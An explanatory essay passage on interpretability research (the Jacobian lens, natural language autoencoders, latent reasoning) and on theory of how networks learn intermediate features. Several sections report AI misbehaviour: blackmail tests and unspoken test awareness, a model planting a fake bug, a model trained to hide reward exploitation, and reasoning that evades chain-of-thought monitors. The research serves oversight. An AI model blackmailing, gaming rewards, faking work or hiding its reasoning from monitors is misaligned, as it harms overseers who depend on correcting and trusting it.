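Claude 3.5 Haiku writes one word at a time, but it sometimes seems to choose a rhyme before it starts the line. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing them and activating a feature for "green" changed the last word of the second line, but only when the researchers made the edit at the line break. They found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the researchers' 30 million features may not have included one for the planned word.

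A later experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed that the planned word also affects the words before it. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When researchers replaced its representation of "fight" with one of "light" at every position in the text, the model ended the line with "morning light" instead, choosing "morning" to fit the rhyme before it had written "light".

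### A lens for words the model could say

The rhyme swap comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Its method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the hidden states for each token in the model's vocabulary. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each input of a function changes each output.

Let h be the hidden state at one layer and one position in a text. A small change to h alters the final layer's hidden states at that position and at later ones. The researchers calculated these effects in 1,000 texts and averaged them:

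J = average of (change in a final hidden state, here or later) / (change in h)

To read a new hidden state, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last step, which turns a final hidden state into a score for every token:

scores = W · norm(J h)

Here W is the model's output matrix and norm rescales the numbers. The tokens with the highest scores are words that this hidden state tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to one context. In a question about legs, a representation of a spider pushes the model towards "8", and in a story it might push it towards "web". In both contexts, it also makes the model more likely to say "spider" if the word becomes relevant.

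In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens gives mostly noise, and in the last few it gives the next word. In the layers between, it often gives words that appear in neither the input nor the output. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". When Claude Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order.

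About 25 of these word directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the hidden states. The researchers call this part of the hidden state the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

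### Swapping the silent step

A readout shows only that a concept can be decoded. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swap the amounts of two concepts in a hidden state. For example, if the state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the edited state contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the rest stays the same. The model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but answered 6 after this swap. Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept with a randomly chosen alternative made the alternative's answer the model's first choice 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Some of the failures could be cases where the model used a memorised shortcut instead of the intermediate concept, so the swap had no effect.

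The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words, so editing them should change what the model says. The "ant" direction tends to produce the word "ant", but replacing the "spider" direction with it made the model give the number of legs on an ant. In the successful trials, swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swapping the numbers directly, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the answer. If the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer, 8, the two swaps would take effect at the same depth.

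The researchers also built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the hidden states for prompts that implied the concept and subtracted the average over all the concepts. Only about 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance lay in the J-space, but swapping that part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space. Most of what a probe finds may therefore contribute little to the answer, even when the network uses the concept.

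One representation can also serve several purposes. When researchers replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China", its answers about the country's capital, language and continent changed to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, which the lens had detected only weakly. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or in a form that the lens doesn't match.

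A training experiment gives similar evidence. Researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, but did not train it on how to do the task. They then tested how it reported on work in which an agent had faked a software bug. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect. Removing 176 directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth" raised the score to 0.22, while the same edit left the original model at 0.25. In a second test, on deceptive role-play, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

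### What the model does without it

The researchers also made swaps in tasks where the model needed a concept but didn't have to name it or reason from it. They replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model answered questions about a Spanish passage, and replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties while it dealt with the length of a line of text:

| Task | Does the lens find the concept? | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
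|---|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | yes | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | yes | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | yes | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | yes | yes | yes |
| Give the line's length | yes | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | yes | F | S |
| Continue the text with lines of the same length | no | breaks lines correctly | breaks lines in the same places |

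The model must represent the language somewhere to continue the passage in Spanish, but it doesn't rely on the representation that the lens finds. It must also track the length of lines to break them in the right place, yet the lens shows no numbers during this task. The length appeared in the J-space only when the question required the model to state it or reason from it.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. The heaviest version of this edit reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. It barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of a text, or finding an answer in a passage. The edited Sonnet 4.5 did worse than an unedited Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on translation, summaries and sonnets. The edit harmed performance on mathematical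 word problems much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the steps in its hidden states.

The researchers describe the tasks that a model can still do after the edit as "automatic", and include one-step recall of facts among them. But the edit also badly reduced scores on TriviaQA, which consists largely of factual questions. The collapse in scores on two-step questions therefore doesn't rule out memorised shortcuts, since the edit may also have made memorised answers harder to recall.

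### Turning hidden states into sentences

The lens gives single tokens, so a concept like "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how the concepts in a readout are related. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that produces whole sentences. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and here the compressed version is ordinary text.

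The method has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one hidden state, inserted in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recreate the hidden state. If h is the original, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average hidden state, the loss and the score are

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

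score = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The score is the R² used for probes, calculated over the whole hidden state.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a hidden state as input. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on short summaries of texts, which Claude Opus 4.5 had written after being told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" where each text stopped. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded descriptions that led to good reconstructions, raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. About 95 per cent of the training text resembled the general text on which language models are first trained, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models.

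The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two parts could have developed a private code. But paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to edit hidden states. For the carrot couplet, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's hidden state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the hidden state. The edit worked about half the time, and the line then usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

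That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another test, a user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common, although the edit didn't tell the model to choose an odd number. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model uses. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

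### Recognising a test without saying so

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and it never mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. But when the verbalizer described the model's hidden states in words, its descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

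Nobody can directly observe whether the model suspected it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied things that should make suspicion more or less likely and checked whether the descriptions changed. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any description referred to a test.

The researchers first compared tests with real use. They found signs that the model was aware of being tested in 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. The rate was above 5 per cent in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested. Next, they added or subtracted a direction associated with being tested, and the measured awareness rose or fell accordingly. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. Measured awareness stayed the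 same or fell in every case, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These checks support a link between the descriptions and what the model represents, but the rates are hard to interpret. Across the whole blackmail evaluation, the method detected awareness less often than the model mentioned it in writing, probably because 50 points cover little of a long response. For some academic benchmarks, a description counted as awareness even if it only mentioned a question's resemblance to the benchmark's format, which is weaker than a suspicion of being tested.

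The July study tested whether such awareness affects behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the blackmail test, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Removing the directions for these and similar words reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The representation therefore had some effect on behaviour, but the model still refused in most of the edited runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

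### When the description adds something

The verbalizer's descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has read. For the carrot couplet, they included references to earlier lines that did not exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims which recurred at neighbouring words were more often true. Removing a true claim from a description made the reconstruction worse than removing a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to be used to check individual claims.

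A more serious possibility is that the verbalizer, itself a capable language model, draws conclusions that the original model did not. A hidden state might represent only an affair, an email and an impending shutdown, and the verbalizer might infer from this neat combination that the scenario is a test. It would then report awareness of being tested more often for evaluations than for real use, and less often for realistic prompts, as the researchers found. The steering results are harder to explain this way, because that experiment changed the original model's hidden states directly without changing the prompts.

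The problem also affects their most impressive practical result. They gave automated investigators a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Using the verbalizer's descriptions, the investigators could identify this motive without seeing the training data. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, which had already learned about those flaws from fictional documents, so its descriptions may partly reflect what it learned from those documents and not just the hidden states.

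### Hidden reasoning that the answer ignores

Some systems are designed to reason without words. In a common design, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input several times before it answers, so a series of vectors takes the place of written steps. The evidence is mixed on whether such models depend on these vectors.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, found that a linear map could largely recover the model's representations of written reasoning steps from its latent reasoning vectors. Yet removing all the vectors changed only 10.7 per cent of answers, while small edits designed to push the model towards the correct answer changed 21 to 24 per cent. The edits show that the vectors can influence the answer, but the removal test better indicates how often the model needs them.

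How much a model's answers depend on its latent vectors also varies with the task. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set each of six vectors to zero, one at a time. In several models, this changed 10 to 20 per cent or more of answers to arithmetic problems, but mostly fewer than 10 per cent of answers to commonsense questions. Stronger models were less sensitive. Zeroing one vector at a time can underestimate the importance of the whole series, because the others may carry the same information.

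Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, identify one reason why a model might ignore its vectors. In systems that answer questions about images, they replaced the vectors with noise, with vectors for a blank image, or with vectors from a question with a different answer. None of these replacements changed the accuracy of one system, UniVLR, by more than 0.5 percentage points. The model could still access the image by another route, just as a model that has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin may not need the concept of Texas.

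Park and colleagues then built a system in which information about the image could reach the answer only through the hidden reasoning. It scored 81.2 per cent on a test of visual detail, compared with 79.6 per cent for the model it was built on. Several earlier systems scored below 40 per cent when the researchers retrained them under the same restriction. A model can therefore reason well through hidden vectors, but it may need a design that gives it no easier way to reach the answer.

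### What overseers can learn from hidden states

People who oversee AI systems often read a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this a promising but possibly fragile opportunity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, has since reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

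One of the institute's tests required models to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only problems that would take at most about 6 minutes. A model that can solve harder problems without written working has less need to write down the steps that an overseer would want to read.

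Tools that read hidden states can recover some of the intermediate steps that a model does not write down. When Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to plant one, the lens showed "fake" before any word about deception appeared in the model's text. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that it had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

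The lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so developers could use it to screen large numbers of conversations. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each hidden state, which makes it impractical to describe every token in a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. The autoencoder is better suited to suggesting explanations that researchers can test by other means.

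Neither tool can rule out a hidden plan. A plan may involve a concept that no single word expresses, or information that the verbalizer can't put into words. Training might also make a harmful behaviour so automatic that it no longer passes through the J-space, just as Sonnet 4.5 could break lines at the right length while the lens showed no numbers.

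## Why do intermediate concepts make a task easier to learn?

The intersections that the taxi network represents and the ratio that Kantamneni and colleagues found in their transformers were not among the training targets. One reason a network might form such concepts is that they reduce how much it has to learn. A training set contains only a tiny share of the possible inputs, but many inputs differ in ways that don't affect the answer. A network that represents what those inputs have in common can learn about all of them from a few examples.

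An intermediate concept only makes a task easier to learn if gradient descent can find it. In the cases theorists have analysed, it can do so because the concept correlates with the target, and the network can pick up this correlation before it has learned the rest of the task. Training tends to miss concepts that would be just as useful but don't correlate with the target.

### A task made of nested synonyms

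Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, measured the saving with an artificial task, the Random Hierarchy Model. A label generates a short group of high-level features, each of these generates a group of lower-level features, and so on down to the symbols that the network receives. Pictures have a loosely similar structure, since a face contains eyes and a mouth, and an eye contains edges. The task has these settings:

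- n_c is the number of labels.
- v is the number of different symbols at each level.
- s is the number of lower-level symbols that each label or feature generates.
- m is the number of different groups that can stand for the same label or feature. These groups are synonyms.
- L is the number of levels of rules between the label and the input.
- d = sᴸ is the length of the input.

A random draw decides which groups are synonyms, and the rules then stay fixed. No group can stand for two different features.

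Suppose each of 10 labels generates a string of eight digits over three levels, with each symbol generating a pair of symbols at the level below. Each level has 10 possible symbols, and each label or feature can generate any of 10 synonymous pairs. The 100 possible pairs of digits therefore fall into ten sets of ten synonyms, one set for each of ten features. If 37 and 02 both stand for feature C, replacing 37 with 02 at the start of a string never changes its label. Replacing each pair of digits with its feature reduces the string to four features, and repeating this gives two features and then the label.

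The label can generate its pair of features in 10 ways, those two features can generate their pairs in 10² ways, and the four features below them can generate theirs in 10⁴ ways. That makes 10⁷ strings for each label and 10⁸ in total, which is every possible string of eight digits. A network without intermediate features would need a table of 100 million entries, but one with the right features would need only three tables of 100 entries each.

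Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep networks on many versions of the task. They looked for the smallest training set, P*, that brought the test error below a tenth of the error from random guessing, and found

P* ≈ n_c · mᴸ

In the example this is 10 × 10³ = 10⁴ strings, or one in every 10,000 possible strings. The law gives only an order of magnitude, because its derivation assumes that m is large and leaves out constant factors. The fraction of possible strings needed shrinks quickly with depth. A fourth level would raise the number of possible strings to 10¹⁶ but the number needed to only about 10⁵.

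Networks with a single hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. Deep networks did too in the lazy regime, where the hidden layers barely change from their random starting weights and so learn no features, which shows that depth alone is not enough. Most of the successful networks had an architecture that grouped neighbouring symbols in the same way as the rules did. This gave them a lot of information about the structure of the task, but Cagnetta and colleagues got similar results from deep networks without this built-in grouping.

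### How labels reveal synonyms

The network never receives the features, but it could detect them by counting how often each label occurs with each pair of digits. If the rules were balanced, strings beginning with 37 would have each of the ten labels 10 per cent of the time. But the rules are random, so some labels generate feature C, which 37 stands for, in the first position more often than others do. One label might therefore have a probability of 13 per cent and another 7 per cent. The probabilities for 02, which also stands for C, are exactly the same because the label affects the first pair only through C. A pair that stands for a different feature will almost certainly have different probabilities.

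The network can use these differences only if they are larger than the random variation in its training data:

typical difference between features, relative to the average ≈ √(mv / mᴸ)

typical sampling noise, relative to the average ≈ √(n_c mv / P)

In the example, the differences are about 32 per cent of the average, so 13 and 7 per cent are typical values. With 10,000 training strings, a given pair appears at the start with a given label about 10 times, give or take 3, so the noise is also about 32 per cent. With 1,000 strings, the expected count is 1, and noise hides the differences. With 100,000, it is 100, give or take 10, and the differences are easy to see. Setting the expressions for the differences and the noise equal gives P = n_c · mᴸ, the same law found in the experiments.

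Gradient descent does this counting automatically. Cagnetta and colleagues show this for a simplified network that sees only the first pair and has a separate input unit for each of the 100 possible pairs. All the weights into its hidden units start equal. In the first training step, the weight from pair μ to hidden unit h changes in proportion to

Σ_α a_hα · [N(μ, α) − N(μ)/n_c] / P

Here N(μ, α) is the number of training strings that begin with μ and have label α, N(μ) is the number that begin with μ, and a_hα is the weight from the hidden unit to the output for label α. The bracket measures how much more often μ occurs with that label than it would by chance. Synonyms have nearly the same counts, so their weights change by nearly the same amount and the hidden unit responds to them the same way. The 100 pairs form ten groups, one for each hidden feature. A later layer can then treat the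 input as a string of four features and group those too.

A clustering method that compares all ten label probabilities at once could use the counts more efficiently, finding the synonyms from about √n_c · mᴸ examples, or roughly 3,000 in this case. Whether ordinary training can match that is an open question.

To see whether full-sized networks also merge synonyms, the researchers replaced every group in an input with a random synonym and measured the effect on each layer:

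sensitivity = (average squared change in the hidden state after the swap) / (average squared difference between the hidden states of two unrelated inputs)

A sensitivity of 0 means the layer's hidden state doesn't depend on which synonym was present. In networks trained on a three-level task, sensitivity fell towards 0 as the training set grew past the size the law predicts, and test error fell with it. Hidden states became insensitive to the lowest-level synonyms from the second layer onwards, to those at the next level from the third, and to those at the highest level from the fourth.

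The output of an accurate network has to be insensitive to these swaps, because they don't change the label. The insensitivity also appears in early layers and in the right order, which is more informative and helps show that the network uses the features. If the second layer no longer distinguishes 37 from 02, later layers can't rely on the particular digits and have only the feature left to use. Solution A to the exclusive-or problem merged (0,1) and (1,0) in the same way.

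### A proof, and a way to need less data

The counting argument was partly heuristic until January 2026, when Ren, Dandi and colleagues proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network can learn the task from roughly mᴸ examples. They train one layer at a time, starting at the bottom, and each layer is trained to predict the label from a single group of symbols. One group isn't enough to predict the label well, so the best possible output is the list of label probabilities for that group. Synonyms share the same list, so the network can use it to represent the feature they stand for. The original rules generally can't be recovered from inputs and labels alone, but the network can learn the task without recovering them.

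The lowest layer needs nearly all of the data. With each step up, the number of examples a layer needs falls by a factor of about m, the number of synonyms. In a three-level task with ten synonyms, the layers need data in the ratio 1,000 to 100 to 10, from lowest to highest. This fits the earlier finding that networks learn all the levels at about the same training-set size, since a training set large enough for the lowest features is more than enough for the others.

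Ren and colleagues suggest that layer-by-layer learning will work on other tasks under three conditions. The answer must correlate with the lower-level parts of the input. Fitting a lower layer to the answer must not introduce errors that later layers can't undo. The fitted layer must also keep different features distinguishable. They present these conditions as sufficient, not necessary. Their proof assumes that the network knows how many symbols form a group, and it doesn't show that shallow networks fail.

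*Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, May 2026) showed that a network can need far less data if it predicts its own hidden variables instead of labels or missing input symbols. A network detects a feature through its correlation with something the network has to predict. Each rule between the two that the network has not yet learned weakens the correlation and multiplies the data needed by about m. The features furthest from the prediction target are therefore the hardest to learn. These are the lowest features when the network predicts labels and the highest when it predicts missing symbols. If the network predicts its own hidden variables, it can learn the lowest features first and then predict those in place of the symbols, so the next level up is no harder to learn than the last.

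The eight-digit example can't illustrate this, because all its strings are equally common and no part of a string helps to predict another. Suppose instead that each feature generates a triple, so that only 100 of the 1,000 possible triples of digits ever occur. The approximate number of examples needed is then:

| What the network predicts | Formula | 3 levels | 6 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | n_c · mᴸ | 10⁴ | 10⁷ |
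| Missing input symbols | v · mᴸ⁺¹ | 10⁵ | 10⁸ |
| Its own hidden variables | v · m³ | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |

The proof applies to a clustering algorithm, but Korchinski and colleagues also measured the effect in networks trained by gradient descent. One was trained with data2vec, an existing method in which a network receives a partly masked input and predicts the hidden states of a slowly updated copy of itself that receives the whole input. The data it needed grew as m to the power of about 2.8, and 3 is within the uncertainty. For transformers of the same size trained to predict missing symbols, the data needed followed the steeper formula in the table.

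In this method the features do become targets, but no person supplies them. The inputs contain no information about which of the highest-level groups share a label, so the method can't discover this. In the example, about 100 more labelled strings should be enough to learn it.

### Climbing a staircase

The Random Hierarchy Model builds its features out of synonyms. Another line of work studies targets in which simple terms help a network to find complicated ones. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, use inputs that are each +1 or −1 and the target

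S_k = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_k

Each product is a parity, since it is −1 when an odd number of its inputs are −1. Each term after the first multiplies the previous term by one more input.

The researchers trained the same five-layer network on two targets, each with 30 inputs. One target was the staircase up to ten inputs, and the other was only its last term, x₁x₂⋯x₁₀. The network learned the whole staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the single term, even though the staircase contains that term. The researchers tracked how much of each term was present in the network's output and found that it learned the staircase's terms in order, from shortest to longest.

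A smaller case shows why. If the target is x₁x₂, its average is 0 whether x₁ is +1 or −1, so x₁ on its own appears irrelevant. If the target is x₁ + x₁x₂, those averages are +1 and −1, so gradient descent finds x₁ easily. Once a hidden unit represents x₁, the network only has to find one more input to combine with it. There are 30,045,015 ways to choose ten inputs out of 30, but a network that learns the staircase one term at a time chooses among at most 30 inputs at each step. Gradient descent doesn't try the options one by one, but the numbers indicate how much the intermediate terms narrow the problem.

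Abbe and colleagues proved a more general result for sums of products in which every product of two or more inputs contains another product from the sum with exactly one input fewer. The time and data needed to learn these functions grow only polynomially with the number of inputs and terms. The proof uses a special network trained one layer at a time, but the experiment used an ordinary architecture and ordinary gradient descent. They conjecture that removing many of the lowest steps makes a staircase unlearnable for ordinary networks, though other algorithms could still learn some of these functions.

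In a staircase function, the simple terms are part of the target, but the network receives only their sum and has to separate them itself.

### Learning a feature and reusing it

The simple part of a task need not be a separate term in the target. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, study targets of the form

f(x) = g(xᵀAx)

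Here x is a list of d numbers, and xᵀAx is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, such as x₁² − x₂². The function g turns this single number into the target. The network is not given A, g or the value of xᵀAx during training.

The network in the proof has two hidden layers before its output. The first keeps its random starting weights. After one step of gradient descent on the second, all of that layer's units respond to the same quantity:

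φ(x) ∝ average over training inputs x′ of f(x′) · K(x, x′)

K measures how similar the random first layer's outputs are for two inputs, so φ is a smoothed version of the target. The smoothing removes the complicated detail that g adds and leaves something very close to xᵀAx. The remaining training only has to fit g, a function of one number.

For d = 100 and g(z) = z³, methods that don't learn features need about d⁶ = 10¹² examples. The three-layer network needs about d⁴ = 10⁸, or d² = 10⁴ under a stronger assumption about its units. Nichani and colleagues also prove that a network with only one hidden layer can't approximate some targets of this kind well without impractically many units or impractically large weights, however much data it has.

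The proof requires g to have a nonzero average slope, so that the target tends to rise or fall with the feature. If g(z) = z² − 1, feature values of z and −z give the same target, so the correlation vanishes and the proof no longer applies. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks* (Fu, Nichani and colleagues, 2024) covers targets like this by relying on the curvature of g instead. A feature can therefore provide a usable signal without a simple correlation with the target, if the learning method can detect that signal.

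Their result also covers several features at once. From about d⁴ examples, the network learns enough to reconstruct all of them, and it can then learn a different target built from the same features. The amount of extra data it needs for the new target depends on the number of features and the target's complexity, but not on the number of inputs. This is a mathematical counterpart of the pendulum experiment, in which Liao and Cao trained a new readout on frozen hidden states.

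Fu and colleagues have to exclude targets that are just the sum of the features, because a network could fit these by learning the sum without representing each feature separately. The network can reuse the features for a new target only if representing them separately helped it fit the old one. Encoding the first person's sex did not help Hinton's family-tree network in this way, because that information was redundant for the questions in its training data.

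### When a useful concept leaves no signal

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the importance of correlation by changing their task's rules so that every group of symbols occurred equally often with every label. The features still existed and would have shortened the task just as much. But even after training on over 90 per cent of all possible inputs, deep networks with the right architecture performed close to chance, particularly when there were more than two symbols.

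With two labels, two symbols and two synonyms, this version of the task is parity. The pairs 00 and 11 stand for one feature and 01 and 10 for the other, so every level is an exclusive-or. Suppose the answer depends on whether four particular bits contain an odd number of ones. Knowing three of the bits still gives only a 50% chance of guessing right, and knowing the parity of any two is no more helpful. Computing the parity of two pairs and then combining the results would work well, but learning the first pair's parity doesn't improve the network's predictions. Four bits are few enough that Rumelhart and colleagues' network could still learn parity, but the difficulty grows rapidly with the number of bits.

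*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) compares training on the answer alone with training on labelled steps. The input is a string of d bits, and the answer is the parity of d/2 of them, but the network isn't told which. With labelled steps, it learns to output the parities of pairs of relevant bits first, then of groups of four, and so on up to the answer. For a 32-bit input, it learns to produce 15 outputs instead of one.

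A simple recurrent network can provably learn the task from labelled steps with a number of updates that grows polynomially with d. Without the steps, gradient descent needs exponentially many updates to do noticeably better than chance. In experiments, a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model, learned the 32-bit task easily with labelled steps. Without them, it had learned nothing after more than two million updates.

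During training, the network receives the correct result of each earlier step, but afterwards it uses its own results. A mistake in one step can therefore cause mistakes in later steps, but Wies and colleagues show that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates on the individual steps. If each of the 15 outputs is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, the answer is wrong at most 1.5 per cent of the time.

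The impossibility result applies only to gradient descent that uses the full average over the data at every update. Other researchers have shown that gradient descent using a few examples at a time can learn parities if the starting weights are designed for the purpose. Wies and colleagues leave open how many of the steps need labels and whether a small fixed number would be enough.

Labelling a step makes it an output, so it is no longer an intermediate concept in the sense used here. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) argues that ordinary training data may already contain such labels, because human teachers tend to point out details that reveal parts of how they reach their own answers. Daniely proves that layer-by-layer training can learn a very deep hierarchy of labels if each complicated label is a simple function of easier ones, even if the network isn't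 told which labels are easier.

### What real data may lack

These results depend on data with an unusually regular structure. In the Random Hierarchy Model, every input has the same tree, all synonyms are equally common, and no group has two meanings. Korchinski and colleagues name the main gaps between their theory and natural language as variable trees (sentences differ in structure), recursive rules (a clause can contain another clause), and dependence on context (the meaning of "bank" depends on the words around it). The staircase proof assumes that the inputs are independent random bits, and the proofs for three-layer networks assume that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere or have a similarly simple distribution.

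The one comparison with real data is rough. Cagnetta and colleagues applied their law to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. If there are three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, the law gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. But the researchers chose those values because they seemed reasonable, without measuring them in the photographs, and a fourth level would multiply the estimate by 5 to 15.

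In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) defend simplified models by comparing them to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and which guides their thinking about harder cases. They accept that real data distributions have so far "defied simple characterization". It is therefore hard to say how often the useful concepts in real data leave the early signal that they always leave in these models.

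Real data may also contain signals that lead a network to the wrong concept. Gradient descent groups inputs that have the same relation to the label, whatever the reason. In the Random Hierarchy Model, two pairs that stand for different features rarely have the same ten label probabilities, so the groups that gradient descent forms are nearly always the true features. If photographs of cows and of green fields have the same labels in a training set, the same process could merge them into one hidden feature that matches neither "cow" nor "field".

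## Why does a next-token predictor compute features its next token does not need?

The concepts in these artificial tasks all help produce the answer the network is trained to give. But networks trained to predict the next token also represent things that make no difference to that token. In Othello, for example, some discs could change owner without changing which moves are legal, yet probes can still recover who owns them.

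In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain features the next token does not need by tracing where their training signal comes from. They call a feature useless for next-token prediction if some optimal predictor of the next token doesn't compute it. A feature may therefore be useless at one word and necessary a few words later.

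### Where a feature's training signal comes from

Take the sentence "My keys are here, but the keys to the car are not", and the feature "this noun is plural".

The word after the first "keys" is "are". A network must represent the noun as plural to predict "are" rather than "is", so the error on that prediction trains it to represent the plural. Rofin and colleagues call this direct learning.

A network can learn to compute a feature at one position because it helps at a later one, which is called pre-caching. In "the keys to the car are", the plural doesn't help predict "to", which could equally follow "key". It helps only after "car", where the verb must agree with "keys". Attention carries information from "keys" to "car", so the error in predicting the verb also trains the hidden state at "keys".

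The model could also mark the second "keys" as plural even if nothing later used that information. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so weights that mark plurals at the first "keys" will tend to mark them at the second too. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing.

Together, the three account for the whole training gradient, which lists how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Choose a hidden state h, at one layer and at position i. Let ∇Lⱼ be the gradient of the loss on the prediction made at position j, and let ∇L̃ⱼ be the same gradient computed with h held constant, so that no training signal passes back through it. Then

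direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇L̃ᵢ

pre-cached = Σ (∇Lⱼ − ∇L̃ⱼ), over positions j after i

shared = Σ ∇L̃ⱼ, over all positions j

Predictions before position i don't depend on h, so they contribute only to the last line. When we add the three lines, the terms with h held constant cancel and leave the ordinary gradient.

The shared part is whatever remains after the other two, so it includes more than its name suggests. Suppose h is the hidden state of the second "keys" at layer 3, but the position at "car" reads "keys" at layer 1. The resulting signal bypasses h and so counts as shared, although it also trains the network to prepare for a later word.

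### Two tasks with a random first half

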